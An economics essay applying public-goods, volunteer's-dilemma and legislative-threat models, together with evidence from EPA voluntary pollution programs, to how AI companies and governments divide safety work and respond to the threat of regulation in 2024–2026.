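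Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among the 1986 paper's surprises that a fixed tax on givers, spent on the public good, reduces their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Similarly, a levy on AI developers to pay for public inspectors might lead each developer to cut its own testing by the amount of the levy. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the result holds only for those who already contribute, and only if the change doesn't push any of them to stop. A company that does no testing has none to cut, so a levy on it could raise total spending on safety.

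Complete crowding out is hard to find. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens to keep or contribute to a group fund. In some sessions he effectively taxed each student two tokens and put the tokens into the fund. Purely self-interested players would have reduced their contributions by two tokens. On average, the students reduced theirs by 71.5% of the tax, which Andreoni took as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving. A company whose customers pay for its reputation has a similar reason to keep testing when the state tests too.

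The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker still. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier studies, reports that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less private giving in experiments, but 6 cents more in other data. Those figures are for charitable donors, and companies with shareholders may react differently. Half a unit is therefore best read as a possibility. The model also leaves out the chance that company effort could reduce voters' support for a law.

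### Why it can pay to commit early to little

Suppose that instead of both sides choosing at the same time, the company fixes its effort first, in a way it can't easily undo, and the state then responds. The company knows that the state will choose s = 5 − f/2, so total safety, G, will be 5 + f/2. Each unit the company adds raises the total by only half a unit, but the company still pays for all of it. It therefore stops when half of 8 − G equals f, at 1.2 units. The same reasoning applies to a state that goes first.

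| Who commits first | Company's effort | State's effort | Total safety | Company's payoff | State's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 4 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Company | 1.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| State | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 24.2 | 35.6 |

The side that goes first does less safety work and gains by it, while the other side ends up worse off. Part of any work the first side does only replaces work the second would have done anyway. If the first side visibly leaves that part undone, the second finds it worth doing. The second side might threaten not to do it, but once the first side's choice is final, carrying out the threat would only hurt the second side.

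A commitment to do little works only if the other side believes it will last. Trump's June 2026 order, under which nothing could be read as authorising a compulsory licence, looks like an early commitment of this kind, but another order could replace it. A company can rewrite its safety framework even more easily. The model therefore fits best where a choice takes years to reverse, such as when a government dismisses its inspectors or a developer builds training systems that don't allow for outside checks.

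People punish those who go first and give little so that others will give more. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested Varian's 1994 prediction that a pair contributes less in total when the player who gains more from a shared account chooses first. They ran the experiment with 192 volunteers at the University of Nottingham. Pairs put in an average of 14.3 tokens when both players chose at once, and 10.2 when the player who gained more went first. The drop was in the predicted direction, but Varian's theory predicted a total of 6, with the first player giving nothing, and only 7% of pairs did exactly that.

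Second players often responded to a stingy first offer by giving less than their own interest called for, so first players didn't get the advantage that theory predicted. Second players were much less willing to reward a generous first player than to punish a stingy one. Together, these findings are discouraging for a company or government that hopes to shame the other by setting an example, at least where the other can profit from it.

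A follow-up, *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), let players choose when to contribute. They avoided the harmful order and tended to delay contributing, so the researchers concluded that the chance to commit early may do less damage than economists had thought. Delay is more worrying in AI, because testing a model after its release can't undo what people have already done with it.

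### A legal minimum on one side only

A safety law can also lead one party to invest less in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. If the regulator holds only the specialist to a minimum level of safety, the developer can cut its own investment, because the specialist has to make up the difference.

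A made-up example shows how this can leave the product less safe than it would be with no law. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally between the developer and the specialist, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no law, each firm adds 1 unit, the product reaches a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 3. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product to a level of 1.8. The developer adds nothing and earns 3.6, while the specialist adds all 1.8 units and earns 0.36, so the law lowers safety from 2 to 1.8.

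If the law instead requires the developer to supply at least 1.2 and the finished product to reach 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. The product is safer and both firms earn more than they did with no law. Laufer and colleagues describe rules on both parties as a commitment mechanism. Each firm was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance.

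The backfiring result depends on the details of the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* includes competition among the specialist firms and makes different assumptions about the cost of safety, and it finds that a minimum safety standard for either party raises safety. It covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not the catastrophic risks that worry governments most, so it doesn't settle which result would hold for those.

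The danger in the backfiring case comes from guaranteeing a result while letting someone else choose how much to contribute to it. A state could make this mistake by itself. If the state in the first model promised to bring total safety up to 6 whatever the company did, the company would contribute nothing and its payoff would rise from 28 to 30. The state would supply all 6 units, and its payoff would fall from 34 to 24.

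### When one actor is enough

Some safety work needs to be done only once. If a company and a public institute both find the same dangerous flaw, only one of them has to warn the people exposed to it, and each may assume the other will. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed games of this kind, in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for all.

Suppose each side gains 5 if either one acts, and acting costs 2. A side that acts gets 3 whatever the other does. A side that waits gets 5 if the other acts and nothing if it doesn't. Each side prefers that the other act, but would rather act itself than have nobody act. If they can agree on who acts, the work gets done without duplication.

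If they can't agree, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to act with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as acting, so neither has a reason to change. Nobody acts 16% of the time, and 36% of the time both act and one of them wastes its money. Each gets 3 on average, no more than it would get by always acting.

Adding more parties makes failure more likely. With one state and five developers, and the same benefit and cost, each party waits about 83% of the time and nobody acts about a third of the time. Diekmann connects such failures to "diffusion of responsibility", psychologists' term for people doing less when others could act instead.

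*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) studies how long parties that can watch each other would wait before volunteering, in the hope that someone else will do it first. The result may be a late warning rather than no warning. A rule that names who must act removes the reason to wait, and its burden is small compared with the harm from a late or missing warning. OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into, which would set such a rule for one kind of warning.

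### When both have to act

Other safety work fails unless both sides do their part. Inspections fail if a company opens its laboratory but the state never hires inspectors, and reporting requirements fail if companies hide dangerous incidents. This is an assurance game, as when several companies each promise to adopt a safeguard once the others have.

Suppose a government and an AI developer each get 4 if both act on safety and 2 if neither does. If only one acts, it gets 0, while the other gets 3 because it benefits a little and spends nothing. Each side then does better by acting if it expects the other to act (4 rather than 3), and by waiting if it expects the other to wait (2 rather than 0).

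Let p be the probability that the other side will act. Acting is then worth 4p on average, and waiting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Acting is at least as good as waiting when p is two-thirds or more. If each side thinks the other is 60% likely to act, acting is worth 2.4 and waiting 2.6, so both wait, even though each would prefer that both act and thinks the other probably will.

The problem here is a lack of confidence that the other side will act, not exploitation, because neither side gains by staying out once the other is in. Going first therefore encourages the other side to join, whereas it has the opposite effect when efforts simply add up. If a company acts visibly and can't easily reverse its decision, the state gets 4 for joining and 3 for staying out, so it joins. A small first step that the company could withdraw would not have the same effect, because the state would still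 get 0 if it joined and the company then changed its mind.

### Testing, security, delay and enforcement

Testing is the safety work in which the two sides' efforts come closest to adding up. A company and a public institute can both look for the same dangerous abilities, and either can be tempted to rely on the other's results. Their tests overlap only partly, because governments have classified knowledge, and Britain's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour in models whose makers run their own tests. One good test may be enough to answer a well-defined question, such as whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but each side may assume the other has run it.

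A company can keep out ordinary criminals on its own. Against a hostile state, it probably needs help from intelligence agencies, which can do little unless the company also secures its own systems. A company's precautions also matter to its rivals, because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, one careless developer could devastate the entire industry while its competitors bore most of the costs. The article argues that compulsory insurance might therefore raise companies' profits as well as safety, by preventing an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

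Whether a developer delays depends heavily on what its rivals do, and delay might not always require a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that rivals may restrain themselves when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises over time, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but endless racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high. A moderate pace is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress.

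This suggests that a state could help bring about a delay without ordering one. If hidden capabilities stop rivals from slowing down, inspectors who can tell each firm how far the others have got might do a good deal to slow them. But the model has only two firms, and with more developers, some of them abroad and beyond the inspectors' reach, each would be less confident that its rivals had slowed too.

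Enforcement is the safety task that most clearly needs both governments and developers. A company can discipline its own staff but can't fine a competitor. The state can, but only if it learns of a breach and the rules are specific enough to break. Anthropic's compliance document for California's SB 53 is thin, which limits what the state can punish.

Classic free-riding is most plausible in testing, where each side could do part of the other's work. In enforcement and the highest levels of security, a side that waits probably does so because it doubts that the other will do its part. The two problems need different remedies, because more testing by companies could lead a government to test less, while a company that opened its systems to inspection could make a government more willing to hire inspectors.

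### Telling free-riding from its rivals

A government or developer may hold back on safety for reasons other than free-riding. One way to tell is to watch how it responds when the other side does more. A free-rider does less, as the state does in the first model. Under most other explanations, the side holding back would respond differently.

Under a sensible division of labour, each side does the work it does best and keeps doing it whatever the other does. Companies run the first tests because they have the models, and the National Security Agency judges the models' hacking ability because it has the expertise. If this fully explained why each side leaves some safety work to the other, every important task would belong to someone, and each side would be building the capacity for its share. The evidence is mixed. The June order assigned work to agencies, but the August framework appears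 to leave out open-weight models, and OpenAI's blueprint treated CAISI as not yet ready for compulsory testing.

Officials may also be waiting to learn more, and waiting can be the right choice. Suppose a rule costs 4 and is worth 10 if the danger is real, and officials think there is an even chance that it is. Passing the rule now is worth 1 on average. If a year of study would settle the question, officials could wait and pass the rule only if the danger proved real. Waiting would then be worth 3 on average, minus half the harm that a real danger would do in that year, so it is better than acting now if that harm is below 4. A government that waits for this reason should pay for the study, say what finding would change its mind, and act when the finding comes. Funding test centres fits this explanation, but ending compulsory reports of safety tests, as Trump did in January 2025, does not,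 because the reports were a cheap source of the missing information.

Disagreement about the risk is harder to separate from free-riding. If the 10 in the state's payoff becomes 4, because its leaders think AI is less dangerous, the state does nothing and the company does 4 units. Someone who saw only these efforts could easily conclude that the state was free-riding on the company. A better clue is what the government wants others to do. A free-rider would want them to do more, so Trump's attempt to stop US states' AI laws points away from free-riding.

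An honest conditional cooperator does more when the other side does more, whereas a free-rider does less. Gächter and colleagues note that many experiments have found conditional cooperators. In an example between companies, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators on the same day that Amodei made that promise. As with the clauses in the companies' frameworks, a claim to be waiting for others is most credible when the condition is specific.

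It is difficult to observe how each side responds to the other because the same event can prompt both to act. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training and the White House arranged its accord. Both did more at about the same time, as conditional cooperators would, but both may have been reacting to the attack. A cleaner test would use a change on one side that is unrelated to the danger, such as an election or a court ruling.

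The change of president in January 2025 comes close to a test of the first model. Federal reporting ended and more companies soon published safety frameworks, which is the direction the model predicts. But the Seoul deadline explains the timing at least as well.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause, partly because governments had moved slowly, fits an assurance game better than the first model. In an assurance game, a party does less when it no longer expects the other side to join in, whereas under the first model a company should do more when it sees the state doing less. If the company's account is honest, it acted because it had lost confidence in governments and rivals, not because it wanted to free-ride on their efforts.

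## Does the threat of regulation make companies do more?

A company may also take precautions because it fears that a legislature will act if it doesn't. If so, a government can get safety work out of companies without passing a law, and a state that appears to be free-riding may be prompting that work with a threat. The legislative threat is the chance, as companies see it, that doing too little will lead to a binding law. If it drives what companies do, their effort should rise and fall with how likely a law looks.

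### Bargaining under a threat

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) sets out an economic model in which a regulator seeks a voluntary agreement with a polluter, and a legislature may impose a law if the talks fail. The version below applies the model to AI safety with invented numbers.

Suppose a law would require a safety level of 10, and complying would cost a company 100. If the company acts voluntarily, it can choose its own methods, so reaching level a costs 0.8a², or 80 for level 10. Let p be the probability that the law passes if the company and the state don't reach a deal.

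At p = 0.4, refusing a deal costs the company 40 on average, so it will accept any safety level a for which 0.8a² is at most 40, or up to about 7.1. If the state values safety in proportion to its level and can legislate for free, it expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of safety without a deal, so it will accept any level of 4 or more.

| Chance of a law | Company's expected cost without a deal | Least the state accepts | Most the company accepts |
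|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 11.2 |

A deal is possible in every row, which matches Segerson and Miceli's finding that, with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. They also found that the agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely, and that if a law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though it may not.

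Bargaining power decides where in the range the deal falls. At p = 0.4, the state gets a safety level of 7.1 if it can make the final offer. If the company can make the final offer, the level is 4, and the company pays 12.8 instead of an expected 40. The state then gets no more safety than it would expect from pursuing the bill without a deal. Zuckerberg said that company leaders drafted the principles of the White House accord themselves, which suggests a deal nearer the company's end of the range.

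Even a small threat can be useful. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 3.5 to the level the company will accept, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.8. A government that wants voluntary safety work therefore gives up a lot by ruling out a law. In this model, Trump's promise never to "stifle" AI was a poor way to bargain, though he may have had other ways to pressure the companies.

Deals can fail if the two sides disagree about how likely a law is to pass. If officials think it has a 40% chance and the company thinks 10%, officials will want at least 4 and the company will offer at most 3.5.

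The model also assumes that the company dislikes the law. Suppose the law would be worth 60 to the company because it would bind careless rivals too. Its net cost would fall from 100 to 40, and at p = 0.4 the company would accept a level of at most 4.5 instead of 7.1. If the law were worth more than 100 to the company, the company would welcome it and the threat would have no effect. Threats should therefore work best on companies that oppose regulation, such as Meta, and worst on those that want it, as Anthropic says it does.

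### Free riders within the industry

When a legislature threatens to regulate a whole industry, each company may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't make this cut themselves, the regulator will tax them $4 per unit emitted, which would lead each to cut 2 units.

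A firm that cuts 2 units loses $4 of profit, and one that cuts 4 units loses $16. Firms that join the voluntary agreement share the cuts equally, so a firm that joins alone has to cut all 4 units. The table shows what one firm earns.

| | Other firm joins | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm joins | $96 | $84 |
| This firm stays out | $100 | $64 |

Each firm does better by staying out if the other joins. If the other stays out, it does better by joining, because the tax would cost it more than making all the cuts itself. So one firm joins and the other rides free. Emissions still fall to 16, but the cuts cost $16 instead of the $8 they would cost if shared. Dawson and Segerson reach a similar result for larger industries, where some firms join and meet the target while the rest ride free.

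A stricter target can undo this. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12, a firm that joins alone has to cut 8 units and earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax. It then has no reason to join alone, so both firms may stay out.

AI developers can't easily make up for one another in this way, because one company's tests do nothing to contain another's agents. The bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would cover Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. If one developer falling short is enough to bring a law, none of them can free-ride, because each has to do its part to prevent it. But if one of them doesn't care whether the law passes, the others can't prevent it, so the threat of a law gives them no reason to do more.

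### Laws that companies can weaken

Companies can also lobby to weaken the law that threatens them. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter that makes campaign contributions to lawmakers in return for a weaker law. The polluter can also break a voluntary agreement without legal penalty, as AI companies can. If it does, the regulator can punish it only by asking the legislature to pass the law.

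Suppose each unit of safety is worth 1 to the public, and reaching level B costs the company B²/20. The best level is then 10, where one more unit costs as much as it is worth. Lawmakers weight the public's welfare by w and the company's contributions by 1 − w. Under Glachant's formula, the law then requires level 10w, which is 6 if w is 0.6. Complying with that law would cost the company 1.8 and the contributions would cost it 1.2, for a total of 3. The company would therefore accept a binding agreement of up to 7.7, which is stricter than the law, because an agreement saves it the cost of lobbying.

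If the agreement isn't binding, the company compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the cost of a law later. Suppose the company counts future costs at half their value. The law then counts for only 1.5 in its decision, and it won't keep any promise above 5.5. It might still sign an agreement at 7, planning to break it, because signing postpones the law. With these numbers, a promise the company will keep can match or beat the law only if the weight it gives the future is at least w.

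*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concludes that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Lobbying may well be that effective for AI, given how much companies and their allies spend in Washington. But AI developers probably do discount the future heavily, since a developer whose lead over its rivals lasts a few months is likely to care far more about its next release than about a law that Congress might pass in two years.

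### The evidence from pollution programs

The best-studied case is the 33/50 program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Participation was voluntary, and the EPA told companies that it was "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining or declining would not affect how closely the agency scrutinized them (Innes and Sam, 2008).

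Releases fell by 55% by 1995, but this figure exaggerates the program's effect. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) notes that 28% of the reduction came before the program began. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Congress had also listed the chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and companies expected compulsory standards from 2000. Some companies were almost certain to be regulated and may have cut early simply to prepare.

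Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to separate the program's effect from these other causes by studying chemical companies and correcting for the possibility that firms already planning cuts were more likely to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. They found that companies had strong reasons to join, including public recognition and the chance to avoid the costs of liability and compulsory rules. Avoiding compulsory rules is the motive that the threat models assume.

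Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and got a less favourable result. Bi and Khanna report that she found the program cut releases significantly in some industries but not in others. According to a 2007 review of voluntary programs in the magazine *Resources*, a recent study that excluded these chemicals, probably hers, found that participation led to higher emissions. Both accounts weaken the earlier result. Khanna herself later found, with Vidovic, that the effect disappeared once they accounted for earlier cuts and general trends.

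Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers counted members. Most studies treated every plant owned by a participating company as a participant. Bi and Khanna used records for 12,463 plants and found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies had joined. In their draft results, releases fell 35% faster each year at participating plants than at others. The gains came from plants that joined in 1991. Those that joined later did no better than plants that never joined. Bi and Khanna had expected that latecomers might benefit from the program's reputation without doing much to earn it.

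The 33/50 studies mostly compare members with non-members, so they can't isolate the effect of the threat, which applied to both. The metal-finishing industry, made up mainly of small firms, offers a better test. In 1995 the EPA proposed compulsory limits on the industry's wastewater, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones. Meanwhile it ran a voluntary program with free audits and technical help. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compares the air emissions of 199 plants, 65 of them members, from before the program started until after it ended.

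Over the whole period, membership made little or no difference. The threat of regulation was associated with large cuts at plants inside and outside the program, and both groups responded strongly when it first appeared and again when it became stricter. Members made more progress than non-members in the later years, so the program may have needed time to work. In 2003 the EPA exempted the industry from the final rule after calculating that it would close half of the specialist workshops, so if the threat caused the cuts, it did so without the rule ever applying to the industry.

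Fear of enforcement can also make companies do more. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, studied the period before the EPA sued the owners of 46 power plants in 1999 for breaking air pollution rules. They used each plant's past emissions and investments to estimate its risk of being sued. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose risk was one standard deviation above average. These plants were responding to the possible enforcement of an existing law, which is easier to predict than a vote in Congress.

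The Resources review found effects of between zero and 28% across programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. Most energy programs achieved about 5% and none more than 10%. Those with stronger rewards and penalties did only slightly better per member, and the incentives mattered more for getting companies to join. The review concluded that voluntary programs are hard to justify when a government wants major changes in behaviour.

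Anyone could also check whether companies in these programs had cut their toxic releases, because American companies had to report them in pounds to a public register. No register shows how carefully a developer tests or guards its models, so AI companies can more easily look as if they are responding to a threat when they are not.

### The threat in AI

The threat of regulation for AI developers has come mostly from US states. California came close to regulating them in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, arguing that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people would use them. The veto reduced the threat but didn't end it, because Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, a lighter law he signed exactly a year later.

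Opponents of state laws then turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed, and in December Trump issued his order against state AI laws.

Two months later the White House intervened against HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent,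 but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI doesn't seem to have hurt him with his party's voters.

Federal preemption can remove the threat of state regulation without replacing it with an equal one. Suppose companies see a 30% chance of a strict law from a state as large as California and, independently, a 10% chance of one from Congress. The chance of at least one is 37%, and the company in the first example would accept a safety level of up to 6.8. If a federal rule blocks state laws, only the 10% chance from Congress remains, and the limit falls to 3.5.

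A federal bill's effect on the threat of regulation depends on whether it sets a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling.

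Obernolte and Trahan developed the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, but its number suggests that they introduced it around 23 July, when H.R. 9917 appeared. The bill would require audits and incident reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one used only inside the company that developed it. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new duties in the same areas. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Companies would then have to meet a federal minimum and would still face the threat of stricter rules from California.

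H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, was sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a similar one. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

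Senators went further in private negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identifies the negotiators as the Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court. It would also override state laws. When Reuters reported these terms on 11 September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

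The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Proposals for the new Congress, which meets in January, range from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

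The election probably raised the chance of a federal law by less than these numbers suggest. To reach 60 votes in the Senate, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Lau and colleagues count six more states where Democrats now control the whole government, so the threat of state regulation may have grown more.

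The election also created a split between the White House and the incoming Congress that looks something like an earlier model by Hansen, which Glachant describes. In that model, a regulator who favours the industry negotiates with it while a legislature that cares about the public threatens a law. Hansen (1997) warned that voluntary agreements can leave society worse off, so an agreement between companies and a friendly president is not evidence that the threat produced enough safety.

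### Does the timing fit?

The table sets changes in the threat beside what companies did at about the same time.

| Period | The threat of a law | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | Fell: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Trump ended compulsory reporting | Published frameworks rose from three to twelve; OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied some of their safeguards to what rivals do |
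| July to September 2025 | Rose: the Senate rejected the freeze on state laws, and California passed SB 53 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Fell: Trump opposed state laws, and Utah's bill died | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then held back Mythos |
| June to August 2026 | Rose: the House bills appeared | OpenAI paused some training and slowed Astra |
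| September 2026 | Rose: the Senate draft leaked | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators; six companies signed the accord |
| November to December 2026 | Rose: Democrats won Congress | Anthropic promised a 14-day wait; companies accepted deadlines for the accord |

The timing fits the theory fairly well from June 2026 and poorly before that. The threat models predict less effort after the SB 1047 veto, yet most of the companies' safety frameworks appeared around then. The Seoul deadline explains their timing better than anything that happened in Sacramento. The conditional clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind added fit a weaker threat, but competition may also explain them.

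Twelve days after the White House wrote to Utah, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It must have been working on the new policy for longer than that, so the letter can't have been the cause. At most, both reflect the same political climate. Anthropic said it had lost confidence that governments would help. That is different from no longer fearing them, though the company's behavior would look the same from outside in either case.

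The delay to Mythos is the clearest mismatch, because it came in spring 2026, when Trump opposed state laws and Congress had no serious frontier bill. Here the company's caution increased the threat of regulation, because its announcement about the model led officials to draft the order on testing. A simple comparison of dates can't show whether a company is responding to lawmakers or lawmakers to the company.

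The summer's incidents are the main rival explanation for what companies did after June. OpenAI stopped its riskiest work in July, before Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill, so no bill in Congress can have caused that first response. But OpenAI's executives could have guessed, without reading H.R. 9917, that an attack on another company would bring calls for a law, and they may have made the pause long and public partly to make a harsh law less likely.

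Comparing companies gives some evidence that the incidents, rather than the threat of regulation, led to the pauses. The House bills and the Senate draft would cover all the leading developers, so if the threat worked as it did in metal finishing, it should have affected all of them. But the best-documented pauses were at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most serious incidents. These two companies were also asking most loudly for a law, so the threat of one should have affected them least. The evidence is limited because Google, Meta and xAI may have delayed models without announcing it.

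The accord is better evidence that the threat of regulation makes companies do more. Meta and xAI had shown little interest in outside checks, but in September, within three weeks of the leak from the Senate, both promised to hire external auditors. However, they made the promise to a president who opposed the Senate's kind of law, at a ceremony he had arranged, and they may have cared more about pleasing him than about Congress. Whether the accord was meant to make a law less likely is a separate question from whether fear of a law led to it.

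The November election is hard to use as a test. Its result may have partly reflected the incidents, since many voters had AI on their minds, and companies could see the result coming in the polls and adjust beforehand. The steps that followed were modest: Anthropic's 14-day wait, OpenAI's loosely defined limits on capability, and deadlines for the accord from a task force that had started work in October. The promises might have been the same if the Republicans had won.

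No statistical method can separate these causes in the AI record, which has about six changes in the threat of regulation and a handful of companies that copy one another. The pollution studies could partly separate them because they covered hundreds or thousands of plants that faced different risks at the same time. A finding that threats had no effect on AI companies would also be hard to interpret, because legislators write more bills when companies behave badly, which can make effective threats look useless or even harmful.

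The bills may eventually allow a better comparison. Several would apply their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If such a bill came close to passing, researchers could compare the safety measures of companies just above that line with those of companies just below it, which face the same rivals and read about the same incidents. The result would be rough because few developers are near the line. Researchers will have another chance to test this if the FRONTIER Act fails in 2027. Companies that acted out of fear of it would then have a reason to loosen their audits and shorten their waits, while those that acted because their own agents had frightened them would not.

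## Do voluntary commitments delay laws or prepare them?

On one view, voluntary commitments delay laws. An AI company that fears legislation can make it less likely by taking just enough precautions to calm the public and weaken support for a stricter bill. The opposing view is that legislators base laws on these commitments, because someone has to try a practice before a government can sensibly require it.

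### How a modest promise can stop a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 1998 working paper published in a journal in 2000, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model forestalling a law as a contest between polluting companies and consumers. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the lobbying determines how strict the law is.

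Campaigning for a law takes time and money, since people have to learn about the problem, find allies and lobby. Companies can therefore avoid a law by voluntarily doing less than it would achieve, as long as consumers end up as well off as they would be after a campaign and its costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has taken no voluntary precautions and a public campaign would win a law requiring a safety level of 10. Each level is worth 1 to the public and the campaign costs the public 4, so its net benefit is 6. To prevent the campaign, the company has to offer more than 6, because its own precautions give campaigners a higher starting point. Suppose each voluntary level adds 0.2 to the level a campaign would win. If the company goes to 7.5, a campaign would win 11.5 at a cost of 4. The net benefit would be 7.5, which the public already has, so it has no reason to start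 a campaign.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary level that prevents it | What the company does | Public's net gain | Public's net gain with no voluntary effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10.5 | Nothing, since the law would require only 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 2.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the three middle rows, the company stops the law and the public is better off as a result. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds generally, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. But they compare voluntary effort with a law that lobbying has already weakened. Consumers are numerous and free-ride on one another's campaigning, so the law they win is laxer than the one that would be best for everybody, and voluntary effort can fall even further short of that standard.

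In the first two rows, cutting the cost of campaigning from 2.4 to 1.6 leaves the public with less, because the company stops trying to prevent the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups. They also favour letting companies agree on voluntary measures together, since each would otherwise leave the work to its rivals. This partly supports the AI companies' request for antitrust clearance.

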